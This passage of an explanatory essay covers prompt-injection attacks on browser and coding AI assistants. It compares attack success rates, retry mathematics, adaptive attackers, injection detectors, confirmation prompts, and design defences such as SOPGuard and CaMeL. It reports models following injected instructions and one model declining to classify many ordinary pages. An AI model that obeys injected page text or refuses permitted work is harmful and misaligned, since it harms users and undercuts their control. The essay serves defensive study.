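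No attack succeeded against auto mode, which is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If attempts are independent, the true rate after *n* tries with no successes could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which here is 0.27%. Ten tries at the same scenario are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. More importantly, Anthropic reused attacks from an older model, so nobody in this test was adjusting an attack to get past auto mode.

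Gray Swan's benchmark compares different companies' models on coding, tool use and screen-based computer use. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, in 9.2%. The rate for most other models was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their content classifiers on but without protections specific to injection.

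### What a 1% success rate means

A rate of 1% sounds small, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described that rate, for an earlier version of Anthropic's browser extension, as a meaningful risk. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

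At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are usually less independent than the formula assumes. At 2.64% per try, it predicts that ten tries would break about 26 of Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios, but only 10 broke, because the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. The effect was stronger in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when this model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts that an attack would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards).

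The formula therefore tends to overstate what an attacker gains by retrying in one place. But as Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each email has a 1% chance of hijacking the assistant that reads it, the attacker will hijack ten assistants on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The formula works only with a rate per attempt. Fable 5.1's 1.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark already includes 15 attempts, so applying the formula for 15 attempts to it would count them twice.

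A rate also depends on the test as much as on the model. The Decoder reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In another Anthropic test, mentioned at the start, the same model's rate was 3.8% without added safeguards, and in the September test it was 2.09%.

### When the attacker adapts

The coding tests show most clearly how much results depend on the attacker. The original version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its tries against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against the same model on the same 40 scenarios was 90.93%. Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the scenarios used in the test and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

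Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The defences may still stop the many real attackers who copy old wording.

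### Detectors of injected text

A detector checks a page for injections before the assistant reads it. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University tested this approach with BrowseSafe++, a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair contains a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector cannot score well just by learning which topics attacked pages tend to cover. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real website.

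General models caught most of the attacks but raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score among them, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Chen and colleagues also trained their own small detector, which wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read the pages' code, 5.77% when it read the accessibility tree and 7.40% when it read a simplified text version.

Half of the pages in this test contained an attack, a far higher share than in ordinary browsing. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, a detector that flags 1.35% of clean pages would raise almost 1,700 false alarms for every page with a real injection. Attacks may be more common in inboxes and résumés, so there would be fewer false alarms per real attack there. But a user who keeps losing access to harmless pages will probably switch the detector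 off.

Chen and colleagues also had 15 models classify each attacked page and, separately, carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack when classifying the page. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, and they had told the models not to pause for confirmation, so these rates are higher than the share of attacks that would have fully succeeded. The results suggest that a separate check before the assistant acts could catch some attacks that the assistant itself would follow.

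Fable 5.1 also declined to classify at least a quarter of the pages, which makes it awkward to use as a detector of suspicious text. When pages were shown as code, it declined 42% of those with attacks and 18% of clean ones.

To test an adaptive attacker, the researchers rewrote each failed injection using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 tries per task. They ran the same 1,024 tasks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without their small detector:

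| Measure | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 tries | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 tries | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| User's task completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, so it would have looked excellent in a test on a fixed list. But it mostly delayed a persistent attacker, and it made more of the user's tasks fail.

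Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors on the pages from their study of leaks between websites. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacks but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe, the forerunner of BrowseSafe++, missed 41% to 64% of the attacks. None of the five both missed few attacks and flagged few clean pages.

These detectors don't protect against a user's jailbreak, because they look for instructions in text that should contain none, and a user's message is supposed to contain them.

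### Asking the user, and staying logged out

In the same December post, OpenAI advised people to use Atlas logged out when a task didn't need their accounts, or to let it sign in only to particular sites. This limits what a redirected assistant can reach, however persuasive the page is. But it can't help when the task needs the account, as in the resignation example, where the agent had to be signed in to the user's email.

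A confirmation request could have stopped that attack, since almost anyone would notice that they were about to resign. People are less likely to notice one extra detail in a long form, especially if they have already approved twenty harmless requests that day. OpenAI told users to check each request carefully but gave no figures on how often users catch an attack. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to make some of these decisions, which leaves fewer to the user but relies again on a model that can be wrong.

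Neither measure restrains a malicious user, who will log in and approve the action.

### Limiting what page text can influence

Other designs restrict what can happen if a page misleads the model. Chrome already uses one, in which a second model approves actions without reading the unfiltered page.

Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to apply the same-origin policy to the assistant as well as to scripts. When the assistant reads something, SOPGuard labels it with the site it came from. If the assistant then writes a new text from several labelled items, the new text inherits all their labels:

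*O*(new text) = *O*(item 1) ∪ *O*(item 2) ∪ …

Before the assistant types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and asks the user. A summary of a bank statement would still carry the bank's label, so the assistant couldn't paste it into a forum without approval.

The researchers added SOPGuard to the open-source browser BrowserOS, and leaks in their benchmark fell to zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the share of tasks completed didn't measurably change. But even without SOPGuard, BrowserOS scored only 0.16 to 0.53 on the three general benchmarks, so a small loss of usefulness would have been hard to detect.

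The count of zero violations excludes transfers that the user approved, so it shows that SOPGuard requests approval at the right moments, but not whether users decide correctly. SOPGuard also relies on the assistant's own model to identify the sources of new text. When Wang and colleagues tried to mislead that step in 100 test cases, leaks rose only slightly. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and that weaker models identify sources less accurately.

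SOPGuard protects only against data moving between sites. It probably wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, because the agent read the malicious email and sent the letter within the same mail service.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, goes further by separating planning from untrusted data. Suppose the shopkeeper asks her assistant to send an invoice to the address in her bookkeeper's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

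1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program: find the email, extract an address, send the invoice to it.
2. A separate model with no access to tools reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the invoice goes out, the software checks the recipient against a set of security rules.

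If the email also contains an instruction to send last year's accounts, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The email can still supply a wrong address, so CaMeL needs the rules as well as the separation.

This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss would probably be larger in a browser. AgentDojo's tools do fixed things, such as sending a message, so a model can plan their use in advance. A browser assistant often has to look at a page to know which button to press, so a planner that never sees the page often can't choose the right one.

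CaMeL and SOPGuard both treat the user's requests as legitimate. If a user asks to post threats, CaMeL's planner will write a program to do so unless its refusal training stops it.

### Better-trained models or built-in limits

Better training has worked well recently. Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks fell eighteenfold in one generation, and Anthropic reported that, among its tests of agent safety, Opus 5 had improved most on injection resistance. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". A well-trained model also works on sites that no designer anticipated, and it doesn't interrupt the user.

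Nobody knows whether a model trained to resist attacks can withstand a stronger attacker until someone builds one. Opus 5 looked robust in the coding tests until Gray Swan improved Shade. If role confusion is as common as measurements inside models suggest, training may teach a model to distrust familiar tricks without teaching it to recognise who is speaking. Defenders of training can fairly reply that hardly any real attacker has Shade's advantages, and that companies can train against each new attack they find.

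Built-in limits don't depend on predicting the attacker's wording. If CaMeL's program has no step for sending the accounts, a cleverer email won't add one. Limits can make an assistant less useful, and they cover only the routes their designers thought of, as the resignation letter shows for SOPGuard. They can still be worthwhile without covering every route. Few people need an assistant that can pay a new recipient or delete an account without asking, so restricting those actions would make it only slightly less useful.

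For actions that are hard to undo, the case for limits is stronger, and better training can reduce how often the assistant runs into them. Both approaches work less well against an attacker who only wants to change the assistant's answer. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive test, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 7.90% of the time when the goal was to change something in an application, and 40.57% when it was only to alter the answer. A false summary involves no action for a user to approve or a classifier to block, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent one. A shopper whose assistant can't spend money without permission may still buy the wrong product on its advice.
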